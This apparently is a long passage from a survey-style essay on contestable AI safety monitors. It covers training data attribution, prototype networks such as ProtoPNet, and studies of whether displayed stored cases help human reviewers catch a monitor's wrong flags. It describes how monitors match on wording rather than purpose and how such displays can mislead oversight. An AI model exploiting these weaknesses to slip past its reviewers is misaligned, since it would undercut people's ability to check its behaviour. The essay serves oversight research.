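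The training examples most related to a model's output can differ from those that most influenced it. Jiao and colleagues tested this on factual statements, giving Llama 3.1 8B ten supporting training examples for each fact. BM25, a keyword search, placed 87% of the supporting examples in its top 50, while LESS placed 4% there. But when the researchers removed each method's top ten examples and retrained the model, it still gave the right fact 39% of the time after BM25's removals and 29% after LESS's. The examples LESS chose looked less relevant but had more effect on the model's answers, so a reviewer might reasonably dismiss them as a malfunction.

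### Two auditors, two sets of cases

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven language models. The methods belong to four families, which use gradients (including influence functions), the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words.

They first measured the rank correlation between the full lists of scores, which was moderate within families of methods and low across them. They call the correlation between gradient and embedding methods negligible. Gradient similarity and influence functions also had a negligible correlation, even though both are gradient methods, and only the two embedding models clearly agreed.

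In a second, less demanding test, Schoenegger and Roth drew random pairs of training examples and checked whether one method's scores could predict which of the two another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between word-overlap and embedding methods. This test fits a separate rule for each item, and the rule can reverse a ranking, which could be one reason it showed agreement that the correlations did not.

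Reviewers see only the top of a list. For each task and pair of methods, Schoenegger and Roth found the document on which the two methods' five nearest examples overlapped most. Gradients and BM25 shared at most one of the five examples on four tasks and two on the other. For gradients and embeddings, the maximum ranged from two to four.

So two honest auditors using different attribution methods could trace the same flag on the lock question to different training examples. One might find a mislabelled bicycle question, while the other finds four questions about burglary. Neither would be mistaken, because the methods measure different things. An operator could also choose whichever method gives the most convincing examples. The decision record should therefore name the attribution method and its settings, and the auditor should choose the method in advance, as with the criterion for faithfulness.

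It is uncertain how far this applies to monitors, because the experiments used text generation, and Schoenegger and Roth warn that simpler classification may give different results. They also report that an earlier comparison on BERT, an older family of language models often used for classification, found much higher correlations between some gradient methods and influence functions. In that comparison, too, those methods agreed only modestly with plain similarity.

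### Leads for repairing the training data

An operator cleaning a training set needs much less from attribution than a reviewer justifying a verdict. People can check the few hundred highest-scoring examples, and a false lead wastes only the time it takes to read.

Jiao and colleagues also tested this use, in the version without safe refusals. They removed the 30 training examples that each method ranked as most unsafe, retrained the model, and had GPT-4o grade its answers to harmful requests. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B's answers received the worst grade on three collections of requests.

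| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| Without 30 chosen by similarity | 29.3% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Without 30 chosen by Wildguard | 27.3% | 86.0% | 58.7% |
| Without 30 chosen by LESS | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |
| Without any unsafe examples | 32.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |

Similarity recognised unsafe examples almost perfectly for this model, but removing the examples LESS chose lowered the rate more. LESS gave the lowest rate of the four selection methods on all three collections, for each of the three models tested. The individual figures are noisy, and the percentages are consistent with tests of only 10 to 30 prompts, each answered five times. On ToxicChat, the model with 30 unsafe examples removed did better than one that had never seen any, probably by chance.

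Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced how 200 fine-tuning examples affected a small language model's refusals. They looked for examples that mainly affected features other than the intended ones, and retraining without those examples raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. Their scores relied on a simplified model of refusal that was right on only 69.6% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 68.0% for always giving the more common answer. An attribution method can apparently find examples worth removing even when it relies on a weak account of the model.

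Once an operator has found a bad example, correcting it may work better than deleting it. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data for four language models, to try to change how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers reliably shifted the behaviour in both directions, and by more than rewriting random examples did. They found the same contrast for refusals of unsafe requests. This supports using influence functions to choose which examples to edit, but the failed deletions are evidence against using influence scores to explain what the original examples did.

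In the toy monitor, correcting the bicycle question's score from 8 to 2 and retraining reduces the lock question's score to 4.8, slightly below what deleting the bicycle question would give. An operator handling an appeal can do the same with a real monitor by using attribution to find suspect labels, having a person correct them without regard to the appeal, then retraining and judging the item again. If the flag repeatedly disappears after retraining on the corrected data but stays after retraining on the uncorrected data, the user has good evidence that the wrong labels caused the flag.

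## Does the monitor see the same similarity that people see?

Deletion tests, label swaps and retraining can show that a stored case affected a verdict, but not why the monitor treated that case as similar to the item. The reader has to guess the reason, and may be misled even when the case is a faithful explanation.

Suppose a landlord asks, "The tenant has moved out and taken the keys. How do I get into the flat?" The nearest stored case is "The tenant has gone out and taken the keys. How do I get into the flat?", which a reviewer rightly flagged because the tenant still lives there. The requests differ by one word but have different purposes. The monitor flags the landlord's question, and a deletion test confirms that, without the stored case, it would have allowed the question.

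The argument that this display misleads has four premises:

1. The stored case changed the verdict because its embedding is close to that of the landlord's question.
2. The display shows both texts, but not what made their embeddings close.
3. A reader who sees the texts together assumes a reason for the similarity, usually one that would matter to a person. Here, the reader may assume that the monitor detected an attempt to enter someone's home.
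4. The embeddings may be close for a different reason, such as nearly identical wording.

A reviewer can therefore form a false belief about the monitor from an accurate display. For example, a reviewer who thinks the monitor recognises intrusion will expect it to flag "My lodger's at work all day and I'd like to go through her things". That request has much the same purpose as the stored case but almost none of its wording.

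A person and a model may judge the same examples to be similar for different reasons. In an example from Poché and colleagues, two objects are both red and round, and a person may think the colour matters while the model uses the shape. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, retells a parable about a father who points out sports cars to his son from a bridge. The boy calls an old red Beetle a sports car because he has concluded that all sports cars are red.

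An auditor can test the fourth premise by measuring the distances between embeddings. Suppose the two questions about the tenant are 0.03 apart, while the landlord's question is 0.30 from "I own an empty flat and have no key for it. What's the best way in?" Changing the wording then moves the embedding ten times as far as changing the purpose. A few hundred such pairs would show whether the monitor's distance depends more on wording or on purpose.

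Disputing the stored label would not help the landlord, because that label is right and the mistake is in the match.

### Networks that decide by comparing examples

Much of the evidence on whether people and networks find things similar for the same reasons comes from prototype networks, which compare each new item with a set of learned prototypes and base the verdict on the similarities. The best-known is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That* and trained to identify 200 bird species.

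ProtoPNet turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, with a list of numbers for each cell. It has ten prototypes for each species, and each prototype is a list of the same length. For each prototype, the network finds the cell at the smallest distance $d$ and converts that distance into a similarity score:

$$s = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite for a perfect match, and the score falls towards zero as the distance grows. The network then multiplies the scores by learned weights and adds them up for each species. In one example, the network correctly identified a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head scored 6.499 against the prototype of that species' head, and its wing scored 4.392 against the wing prototype.

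Training first pulls each photograph towards a prototype of its own species and away from the prototypes of other species. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of that species, so that people can look at it. Finally, it adjusts the weights. Depending on the underlying network, ProtoPNet was between 3.5 points less accurate and 2.9 points more accurate than an ordinary network of the same design.

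*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such networks, gives three reasons researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: the final step is a simple weighted sum, the verdict depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two are true by design, but the third depends on whether a match means the same thing to a person as it does in the network's calculation.

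*ProtoTEx* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to propaganda in news articles. A language model turns a sentence into an embedding, and the network measures the embedding's distance to each of 20 prototypes. A weighted sum of those distances gives the verdict. One prototype represents all sentences without propaganda, because the main thing they have in common is that they lack the features of propaganda. To explain a verdict, the program shows the training sentence nearest to each of the five most influential prototypes. ProtoTEx never replaces its prototypes with real examples, so each displayed sentence stands in for the point that the network used.

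ProtoTEx reached an F1 of 0.75, the same as the language model alone, while a nearest-neighbour vote using that language model reached 0.67. But readers have to work out for themselves how the examples it retrieves resemble the input. For a sentence in which a politician's scandal "has set off a feeding frenzy", it retrieved one that calls an investigation "a witch hunt" and another about what the FBI expects people to believe. A reader could conclude that the network reacts to loaded phrases, to political scandals or to any mention of an investigation. Das and colleagues highlight the loaded phrases in their paper, but the model does not produce those highlights. Readers who saw the retrieved sentences predicted the network's verdict correctly 50% of the time, compared with 43.3% for readers who saw random ones.

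### A bird's head on its stomach

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that showing a match explains a decision only if the network rates things as similar for the same reasons a person would. Otherwise the person would have to interpret the network's internal numbers, which nobody can do. They conclude that ProtoPNet should rate two patches as similar if and only if a person sees them as similar, and they tested both directions.

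In the first experiment, researchers altered small areas of correctly classified photographs by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for people to notice. The network still named the right species, but in one example it now matched the prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the real head had received. The alterations could move at least one of the five strongest matches in 99.5% of photographs with one network and 93.0% with another. Training the networks to resist such alterations cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also lowered their accuracy, from 75.8% to 56.3% for the first and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the second.

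For the second test, the researchers applied heavy JPEG compression to the training photographs of half the species. People can hardly see the difference, but similarity scores dropped sharply when the networks were given uncompressed test photographs of those species. Accuracy fell from between 80% and 82% to between 45% and 50%. The networks had learned to use traces of compression to tell species apart, but the displayed patches of heads and wings did not show this. Compressing training photographs at random, regardless of species, removed most but not all of the problem.

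The second test is more worrying for safety monitors because it needs no attacker. Suppose an operator collects its flagged cases from a complaints form and its allowed cases from ordinary chat logs. The monitor might match new items partly on leftover formatting from the form, while reviewers look for a shared purpose. Hoffmann and colleagues do not dispute that prototypes are often useful, and they expect people to notice strange matches between birds easily. They worry more about medical images, where people have less intuition for which matches are sensible.

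### What 950 people made of the explanations

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how people interpret such explanations in 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants had little experience of machine learning. Besides ProtoPNet, the studies covered GradCAM and BagNet, which colour the parts of an image that support a prediction, and ProtoTree, which compares an image with prototypes in a series of yes-or-no steps.

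In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four predictions about the same image and tried to pick the correct prediction, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The researchers hid species names to keep people from relying on what they already knew. They also simplified the prototype displays. For ProtoPNet, participants saw the matched patches but not the scores or weights, and for ProtoTree, they made only the last two decisions in a tree with up to ten steps.

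The table gives the results for birds. The last column covers images that the model had classified correctly.

| Method | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Correct choice among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

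Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust predictions even when they are wrong. The study didn't measure how much the explanations raised that trust, because no group judged the predictions without explanations. The researchers left that group out because the species names were hidden, so its members would have had no basis for judging. People believed 53.6% of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions, which is close enough to 50% for chance to explain the difference. They believed its correct predictions 19.6 points more often, a larger gap than for the other methods.

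Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the part of the photograph the network had matched with it. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the researchers found no significant correlation in either task. However, the reported p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, are consistent with about ten data points, so the ProtoPNet comparison could have missed a fairly strong relationship.

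Some of the gap may come from the questionnaire. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that fine-grained ratings of vague concepts are unreliable, and criticizes HIVE for hiding the activation values that the networks use. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) points out that people use numerical scales differently, so many researchers now ask them which of two items is closer to a third.

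Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses or 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones. An operator therefore can't treat users' enthusiasm for a case display as evidence that the users understand the matches.

### Newer measurements of the gap

Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, measured the gap between model and human similarity with comparisons instead of ratings. They showed 115 people two pairs of words or images at a time and asked which pair was more similar. Seven text embedding models matched people's choices in 57% to 69% of the word comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

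People also disagreed with each other. When exactly two participants judged the same comparison, they made the same choice only 53% of the time, so a model could not have agreed closely with all of them. Whole requests give people more information than the single words and images used in these comparisons, but they also have more aspects to compare, including topic, tone and purpose.

Part of the disagreement may arise because similarity depends on context. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) give the example of picking the odd one out among a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Under fixed embeddings, the dog is the odd one out because the other two are vehicles. When people saw the three beside a picture of a deer, they chose the canoe because the other two pictures contain animals. A model that adjusted its similarity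 scores to the context image predicted people's choices up to 15% more accurately than one that did not.

For a monitor, the policy could provide the context. A question about a bicycle lock is similar to one about a front door under a rule on defeating locks, but not under a rule on entering homes. A monitor with one fixed distance measure has to use the same neighbours for a question under both rules. Born and colleagues tested only images, so it is uncertain how much a separate distance measure for each rule would help.

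*Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports prototypes about 17% closer to the input than those of the best earlier method. The measures were automatic stand-ins for human perception, and nobody asked people whether the matches looked better. Such stand-ins can fail, as in HIVE, where three automatic measures of heatmap quality were almost unrelated to participants' confidence in the predictions.

### Matching on tone instead of purpose

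Karne (2026) found in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that safety monitors tend to treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. If a monitor's embeddings share this tendency, it may retrieve cases that resemble an item more in explicitness than in purpose.

If the monitor matches questions by tone, a crime novelist who asks "How does a burglar break into a flat?" might see five blunt questions from people who wanted to commit burglary. A reviewer would probably think the five questions were matched to the novelist's by purpose. Correcting labels would not help the novelist, because all five labels are right. The operator would need to add blunt but harmless questions to the library, or change how the monitor measures distance between questions.

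### Can a better display or distance close the gap?

One remedy is to show which parts matched. ProtoPNet already draws a box around them, but a box around a bird's head does not show whether its colour or its shape produced the match. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore adds an explanation of the prototypes. In text, a monitor could highlight the words that did most to bring two embeddings close together. The highlights have to come from the distance calculation, because a person or another model would tend to mark the words that ought to matter. In the landlord's case, accurate highlights would fall on the wording that the two questions share and pass over "moved" and "gone". A careful reviewer would then notice the bad match, but the highlights would not change the monitor's verdict.

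Ross's method goes further by changing which features the model uses. People mark features that should be irrelevant, and training penalises the model when small changes to those features affect its output. An operator could try this with phrases such as "without the key", but a phrase that is irrelevant in one request may be decisive in another.

Another remedy is to show the nearest case with the opposite label. Next to the flagged question about the tenant, the landlord's reviewer might see an allowed one, such as "The tenant has moved out and left the keys. How do I change the lock?" Both cases mention a tenant and keys, so the reviewer can infer that those words alone do not separate flagged questions from allowed ones. The contrast also draws attention to whether the tenant still lives there. But the same distance measure selects both cases, so if it tracks tone, the reviewer will see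 the allowed case that is closest in tone.

*Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which participants used example pictures to decide whether another picture showed a butterfly or a moth. Examples chosen with a distance trained partly on human judgements made participants 34.8% more accurate than examples chosen with an ordinary classifier's distance, and 17.8% more accurate than a random baseline. The ordinary classifier's examples were therefore worse than the random baseline.

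To train their distance, Liu and colleagues asked people which of two pictures was more similar to a reference picture. If $r$ is the reference, $a$ the picture people chose and $b$ the other, the penalty is:

$$\max\big(d(r, a) - d(r, b) + 1,\; 0\big)$$

If $a$ is at distance 3 and $b$ is at 3.4, the penalty is 0.6, and it disappears once $a$ is closer than $b$ by at least 1. Training gives this penalty and the usual classification error equal weight. On chest X-rays, people with no medical training identified pneumonia with 79.1% accuracy using the resulting examples, 15.3% higher than with examples from the ordinary classifier.

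The monitor has to use the same embedding to reach its verdict and to choose the examples it displays. Liu and colleagues call it "persuasion rather than justification" to leave the monitor unchanged and use a second distance, trained on human judgments, only to choose attractive examples. That approach is easier, but the examples would seem plausible without faithfully reflecting how the monitor reached its verdict.

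The method also helps more when people's sense of similarity matches the categories the model has to learn. Liu and colleagues simulated a person sorting fictional insects into two species. When that person's sense of similarity carried no information about the species, the human-trained distance gave 75.9% accuracy and the ordinary one 75.3%. When judging by similarity alone would have been right 92% of the time, the figures were 94.9% and 89.7%. Reviewers who compare requests by their wording would therefore teach a monitor to do the same. The operator should instead ask them which of two requests has the same purpose as the reference, and check that they agree with each other before training on their answers. Because the new distance would also change which cases are counted in the vote, the operator would have to measure missed harmful items and false flags again before using it.

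## Do the cases help people notice the monitor's mistakes?

Suppose the user who asked the lock question does live in the flat, so the flag is wrong. A reviewer sees the question, the verdict and the five stored cases, and must uphold or overrule the flag. The reviewer might doubt the flag after reading the locked-out tenant's question, or might wrongly uphold it because of the four burglary questions. Predicting what the reviewer will do takes experiments with people, because deletion tests and label swaps measure only the monitor.

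### Measuring reliance on a verdict

The simplest studies count how often people accept wrong advice (over-reliance) and how often they reject right advice (under-reliance). But a person who would have made the same mistake without any advice also counts as over-reliant. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, therefore had people answer alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. They used two measures that Schemmer and colleagues had proposed. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the AI is right:

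$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{first answer wrong, AI right, final answer right}}{\text{first answer wrong, AI right}}$$

Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people keep when the AI is wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{first answer right, AI wrong, final answer right}}{\text{first answer right, AI wrong}}$$

Suppose two equally skilled reviewers judge the same 100 items, then judge them again after seeing the monitor's verdicts. The second reviewer also sees stored cases. The numbers are invented.

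| First answer | Monitor | Items | Finally right, without cases | Finally right, with cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 | 13 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 2 |

With cases, relative AI reliance is lower (0.65 instead of 0.75) and relative self-reliance is higher (0.8 instead of 0.4). Alone, each reviewer is right on 70 items and the monitor on 80. The reviewer without cases finishes with 79 right, so the operator would have done slightly better using the monitor alone. The reviewer with cases finishes with 83, more than either the reviewer or the monitor gets right alone, which researchers call complementary performance.

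Neither measure includes the last row, where the reviewer initially makes the same mistake as the monitor. But cases could be especially useful there, because a reviewer who already agrees with the verdict has no reason to reconsider unless they see one on the screen.

These measures cover only the items that reach a reviewer. If the queue contains only flagged items, reviewers can overrule wrong flags, but showing them cases won't help them find the harmful items that the monitor allowed.

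### Examples that exposed the AI's errors

The most encouraging result comes from *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023). Half of the 26 participants judged from census profiles whether people earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed people's professions from online biographies. Each participant judged 16 items alone, then judged them again with an AI's prediction. They also saw how much each feature contributed to the prediction for eight of the items, and the two most similar training examples for the other eight, each with its true label and the AI's prediction for it. The researchers chose the items so that the AI was right on 10 of the 16.

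On the income task, participants were right 61.1% of the time alone, 60.6% with feature weights and 71.1% with examples. On the biography task, they were right 60.0%, 64.4% and 71.2% of the time. With examples, participants and the AI together did better than either alone on both tasks. Copying the label of the nearest example would have been right only 63% and 60% of the time, respectively, so participants must have done some reasoning of their own.

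Pooling the published counts over both tasks gives a relative self-reliance of 63% with examples and 42% with feature weights, and a relative AI reliance of 62% with examples and 71% with feature weights. When the participant and the AI had both been wrong, participants found the right answer in 10 of 40 decisions with examples and 3 of 47 with feature weights.

Much of the benefit seems to come from showing the AI's prediction beside the true label, which let participants see when the AI had made mistakes on similar items. The next table, also calculated from the published counts, groups the decisions by how the AI did on the two examples.

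| The AI's record on the two examples | AI wrong on the item: people ended up right | AI right, first answer wrong: people ended up right |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both | 9 of 33 | 21 of 27 |
| Right on one | 5 of 22 | 5 of 15 |
| Wrong on both | 20 of 23 | Never occurred |

When the display showed two AI errors side by side, the AI was always wrong about the current item too, and participants nearly always reached the right answer. A single error didn't help. Participants corrected wrong predictions about as rarely as when the display showed no errors, and they accepted right predictions much less often. The counts are small and show only a correlation between the display and the decisions, but participants' comments as they worked support the explanation that the displayed errors influenced their decisions.

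Most case displays for monitors show how a person labelled each stored case but not how the monitor would have classified it. Suppose the monitor had flagged the locked-out tenant's question too, and a person had later allowed it. A display with both verdicts would show the reviewer that the monitor gets questions like this wrong. The operator would have to use the monitor's verdicts on cases it had not trained on, since a model is usually right about its own training examples.

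The study is weaker evidence that examples help more than a verdict alone, because no group saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. Part of the gain over working alone may have come from the prediction, or from seeing each item a second time. The effect was statistically significant for biographies (p = 0.04) but not quite for incomes (p = 0.07). Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory and say that thinking aloud may have made people more careful than usual. Most participants had graduate degrees and experience with machine learning, which a typical review team would not have.

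### When the neighbours all agree with the prediction

A larger study, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), did include the missing control group. It asked 320 people to decide whether an image classifier's label was right. Everyone saw the label, the classifier's confidence and three typical images of the predicted class. Some also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that supported the label, and others saw the three training images nearest to the one being judged.

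| Extra information | ImageNet (1,000 varied categories) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heat map (GradCAM) | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heat map (Extremal Perturbation) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Three nearest images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The nearest images gave the best result on ImageNet but made people significantly worse at judging dog breeds. This may be because the program searched only within the predicted class, so the three images always matched the label. If the classifier mistakes a teapot for a helmet, three pictures of helmets make the error obvious, but if it mistakes one terrier for another, three similar-looking terriers make the wrong breed seem right.

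Every group did worse on dogs than it would have done by rejecting every label. Two thirds of the images in the experiment's pool had a wrong label, so that rule would have been right about 67% of the time. When Nguyen and colleagues set aside the deliberately manipulated images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice, people still did worse on dogs than a program that accepted any label above a confidence threshold.

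*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) reports the same kind of failure with birds: 21 users of a nearest-neighbour classifier failed to reject the label "Western gull" for a California gull. Showing a reviewer only the cases that match the verdict, as Su and colleagues suggest for some displays, puts the reviewer in the same position as those users. A reviewer would notice that four burglary cases were irrelevant, but would probably miss the monitor's mistake if the four cases differed from the user's question only in purpose.

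Examples can also help when the stakes are higher. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* compared three kinds of explanation for people deciding which mushrooms to pick, and found that nearest-neighbour examples improved decisions the most. The effects varied by mushroom, and explanations seemed to work particularly well when they gave people a reason to doubt the AI's classification.

### Examples that made people more trusting

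Casolin and colleagues had 274 people identify birds using a reference picture for each species and advice from an AI, which was right on 7 of the 12 images. The advice came with no explanation, with the important parts of the image highlighted, with the two nearest training images, or with both.

| Explanation | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
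|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Highlighting | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Examples | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Both | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

They conclude that no style of explanation improved reliance over advice alone. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they write that people relied on the AI more appropriately with examples than with highlighting. The second statement concerns only relative AI reliance, meaning that people with examples were better at accepting right advice. They were also worse at rejecting wrong advice, with relative self-reliance significantly lower than in the group without explanations. Examples made people more willing to follow the AI whether or not it was right. The two effects roughly cancelled out, with accuracy rising by 7.3 points with examples and by 7.2 without any explanation.

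These effects would not cancel out in a queue where most flags are right. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 flags, of which 50 are wrong, and would judge 80% of each kind correctly on their own. If examples shifted reliance as much as they did in this experiment, reviewers would uphold about 15 more right flags and about 4 more wrong ones. Overall accuracy would improve, and the operator might report a success, even though reviewers had upheld flags against more harmless users. An evaluation of a contestable monitor should therefore report separately how many wrong flags reviewers overrule.

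In the second part of the experiment, participants guessed the AI's suggestion from its explanation. When the AI was wrong and the examples were good, participants shown examples guessed its suggestion about 34 percentage points more accurately than those shown highlighting. So a display can help people predict a system's mistakes without helping them reject those mistakes.

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) tested nearest neighbours in a much larger experiment. 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and 561 predicted the main tree species in an area of forest. Participants made 32 predictions before and after seeing the AI's. According to Casolin and colleagues, feature-based explanations helped people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones, but examples did not. Chen and colleagues suggest that their own result differed because people in the earlier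 experiment saw only examples that the AI had classified correctly, one from each class. Those people could not see the AI fail on a similar item, which was the most useful warning in Chen and colleagues' study.

Morrison and colleagues (2024) varied whether the explanations for bird identifications were correct. According to Casolin and colleagues' summary, examples that disagreed with the AI's suggestion were particularly deceptive, and correct examples shown with wrong advice misled experts more than non-experts. The AI was much more accurate than many participants, so trusting it was a good strategy overall. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) also reported that incorrect explanations lowered accuracy in bird identification, particularly among non-experts.

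### What separates the good results from the bad

*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis of explanations of all kinds, which found no significant difference in people's performance between AI advice with and without an explanation. Examples, however, have had large effects in both directions, and some of these effects are due to what the display included. Chen and colleagues showed true labels and the AI's own errors. Casolin and colleagues left both out to avoid giving the example group extra information. This made the comparison fairer, but people saw two pictures that looked like the bird in question and nothing to suggest that the AI was wrong.

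People also need to tell a good match from a bad one, which they could do with everyday objects but not with dog breeds. The lock question is closer to the everyday objects, because content moderators usually know their policy well. When a reviewer without a computing background has to approve an agent's shell command, the task is closer to the dog breeds, because the stored commands may all look alike to them.

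The evidence on expertise is mixed. In Chen and colleagues' study, the five participants who did worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples, perhaps because people can notice the AI's past errors without knowing the subject. In Casolin and colleagues' experiment, the change in reliance appeared only among people who started out at least as accurate as the AI. Skilled reviewers are right more often, so examples that make people more trusting can lead them to give up more correct answers.

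The task can affect how many errors people catch as much as the kind of explanation does. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people advice that was right 60% of the time, with explanations written by a language model. On questions from a law school admission test, people with these explanations corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only its answer. On visual puzzles, people with such explanations corrected 16.2%, the lowest rate of any group with AI support, although the differences between groups could have been due to chance. One possible reason is that a reader can check a verbal argument line by line, but has to work out a visual pattern again to check an explanation of it. A stored case is easy to check when the reviewer can see why its label is right, which is an argument for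 storing a reason with each case.

Most of these experiments also included far more errors than a usable monitor would make, to have enough to study. The AI was wrong on 37.5% of the items in Chen and colleagues' study and 42% in Casolin and colleagues' study. Reviewers may pay less attention to the cases when only one flag in twenty is wrong, but none of these studies measured that.

### Convincing a reviewer or correcting one

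An operator who cannot run such an experiment may ask reviewers which display they prefer. *Cases are King*, by Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, shows why the answers could mislead. Its 89 participants saw predictions of whether people leaving a pub were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Each prediction came with the most similar past case, shown either alone, with a summary of the similarities, or with the most similar case that had the opposite outcome. Participants rated how informative and convincing the explanation was and whether they would trust the system in future, but they did not have to say whether the prediction was right.

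Adding the opposite case lowered all three ratings. Gates and colleagues had expected it to raise them, and they describe the result as detrimental. But about half of the predictions were wrong, and participants did not know which. With a system that unreliable, a display that makes people less convinced may well be better. An operator who followed the ratings would remove the locked-out tenant from the screen and keep the four burglary questions. The wrong predictions affected the ratings, apparently by lowering them, so people may have noticed some of the errors. The experiment cannot show whether they would have acted on those errors.

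Other studies have found that people do not always prefer what helps them. Of the 11 participants who told Chen and colleagues that they preferred feature weights, 7 had done better with examples. In an experiment with visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues showed people the AI's answer, then its explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer. After the explanation, it was 48.8%, but people were more confident. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. However, people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, so the explanations did not help them catch errors.

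### What happened with professional moderators

Very little of this research involves the work that safety reviewers do. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys more than 100 papers, and judging toxic comments appears only once in its list of decision tasks, which ranges from chess to loan approval.

The closest field evidence comes from a study at Snapchat, although none of its explanations contained stored cases. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves et al., 2024) asked 25 of the platform's professional moderators to judge 2,400 posts each. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with the general policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with structured explanations, which mark, for example, the words that identify a target or compare people to animals.

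The general rules made no difference to speed. Structured explanations saved moderators an average of 1.34 seconds per post (7.4%), or about 18 minutes over 800 posts. After the experiment, 84% of the moderators said they preferred structured explanations. Some of the measured effect depended on practice, since every moderator who was slower with structured explanations had started the experiment with them.

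The explanations did not change the moderators' accuracy, even on the posts that Calabrese and colleagues had included to imitate a fallible system. These were harmless posts presented as violations and harmful posts with the wrong explanation, each making up 10% of the total. The explanations therefore did not help moderators notice wrong flags. The result is still reassuring about over-reliance, because an earlier study by Wang and others had found that wrong explanations could change crowdworkers' minds about whether a post was hateful. The researchers had not expected experienced staff to improve, and they measured accuracy against labels from crowdworkers, who may know the rules less well than the moderators do.

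Stored cases would probably not save time as marked words do, because each case adds new text, while marked words point to part of a post that the moderator has to read anyway. At 240 words a minute, reading five stored posts of 20 words each takes 25 seconds, which is longer than the average of 18 seconds that the Snapchat moderators spent on a post. An operator might therefore show cases only for appeals or close votes.

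More recent work on moderation has not tested cases either. A preregistered experiment in *ComplLLM* (2026) asked people to catch labelling errors in conversations. They worked with either no help, a list of features such as insults, a short explanation of the most relevant behaviour, or only an AI's label. No published study appears to have tested whether stored cases help moderators or other safety reviewers catch a monitor's mistakes. An operator that introduces cases for that purpose needs to measure their effect on its own reviewers against a control group that sees only the verdict.

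### Can language models stand in for the reviewers?

Trials with human participants are slow and expensive. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) propose using language models as substitute participants to find out which kinds of explanation work best. They repeated five published studies with 14 models and compared how the models and the human participants ranked the explanations. They require only that the rankings match, because a model can misjudge how well each explanation works and still put them in the right order.

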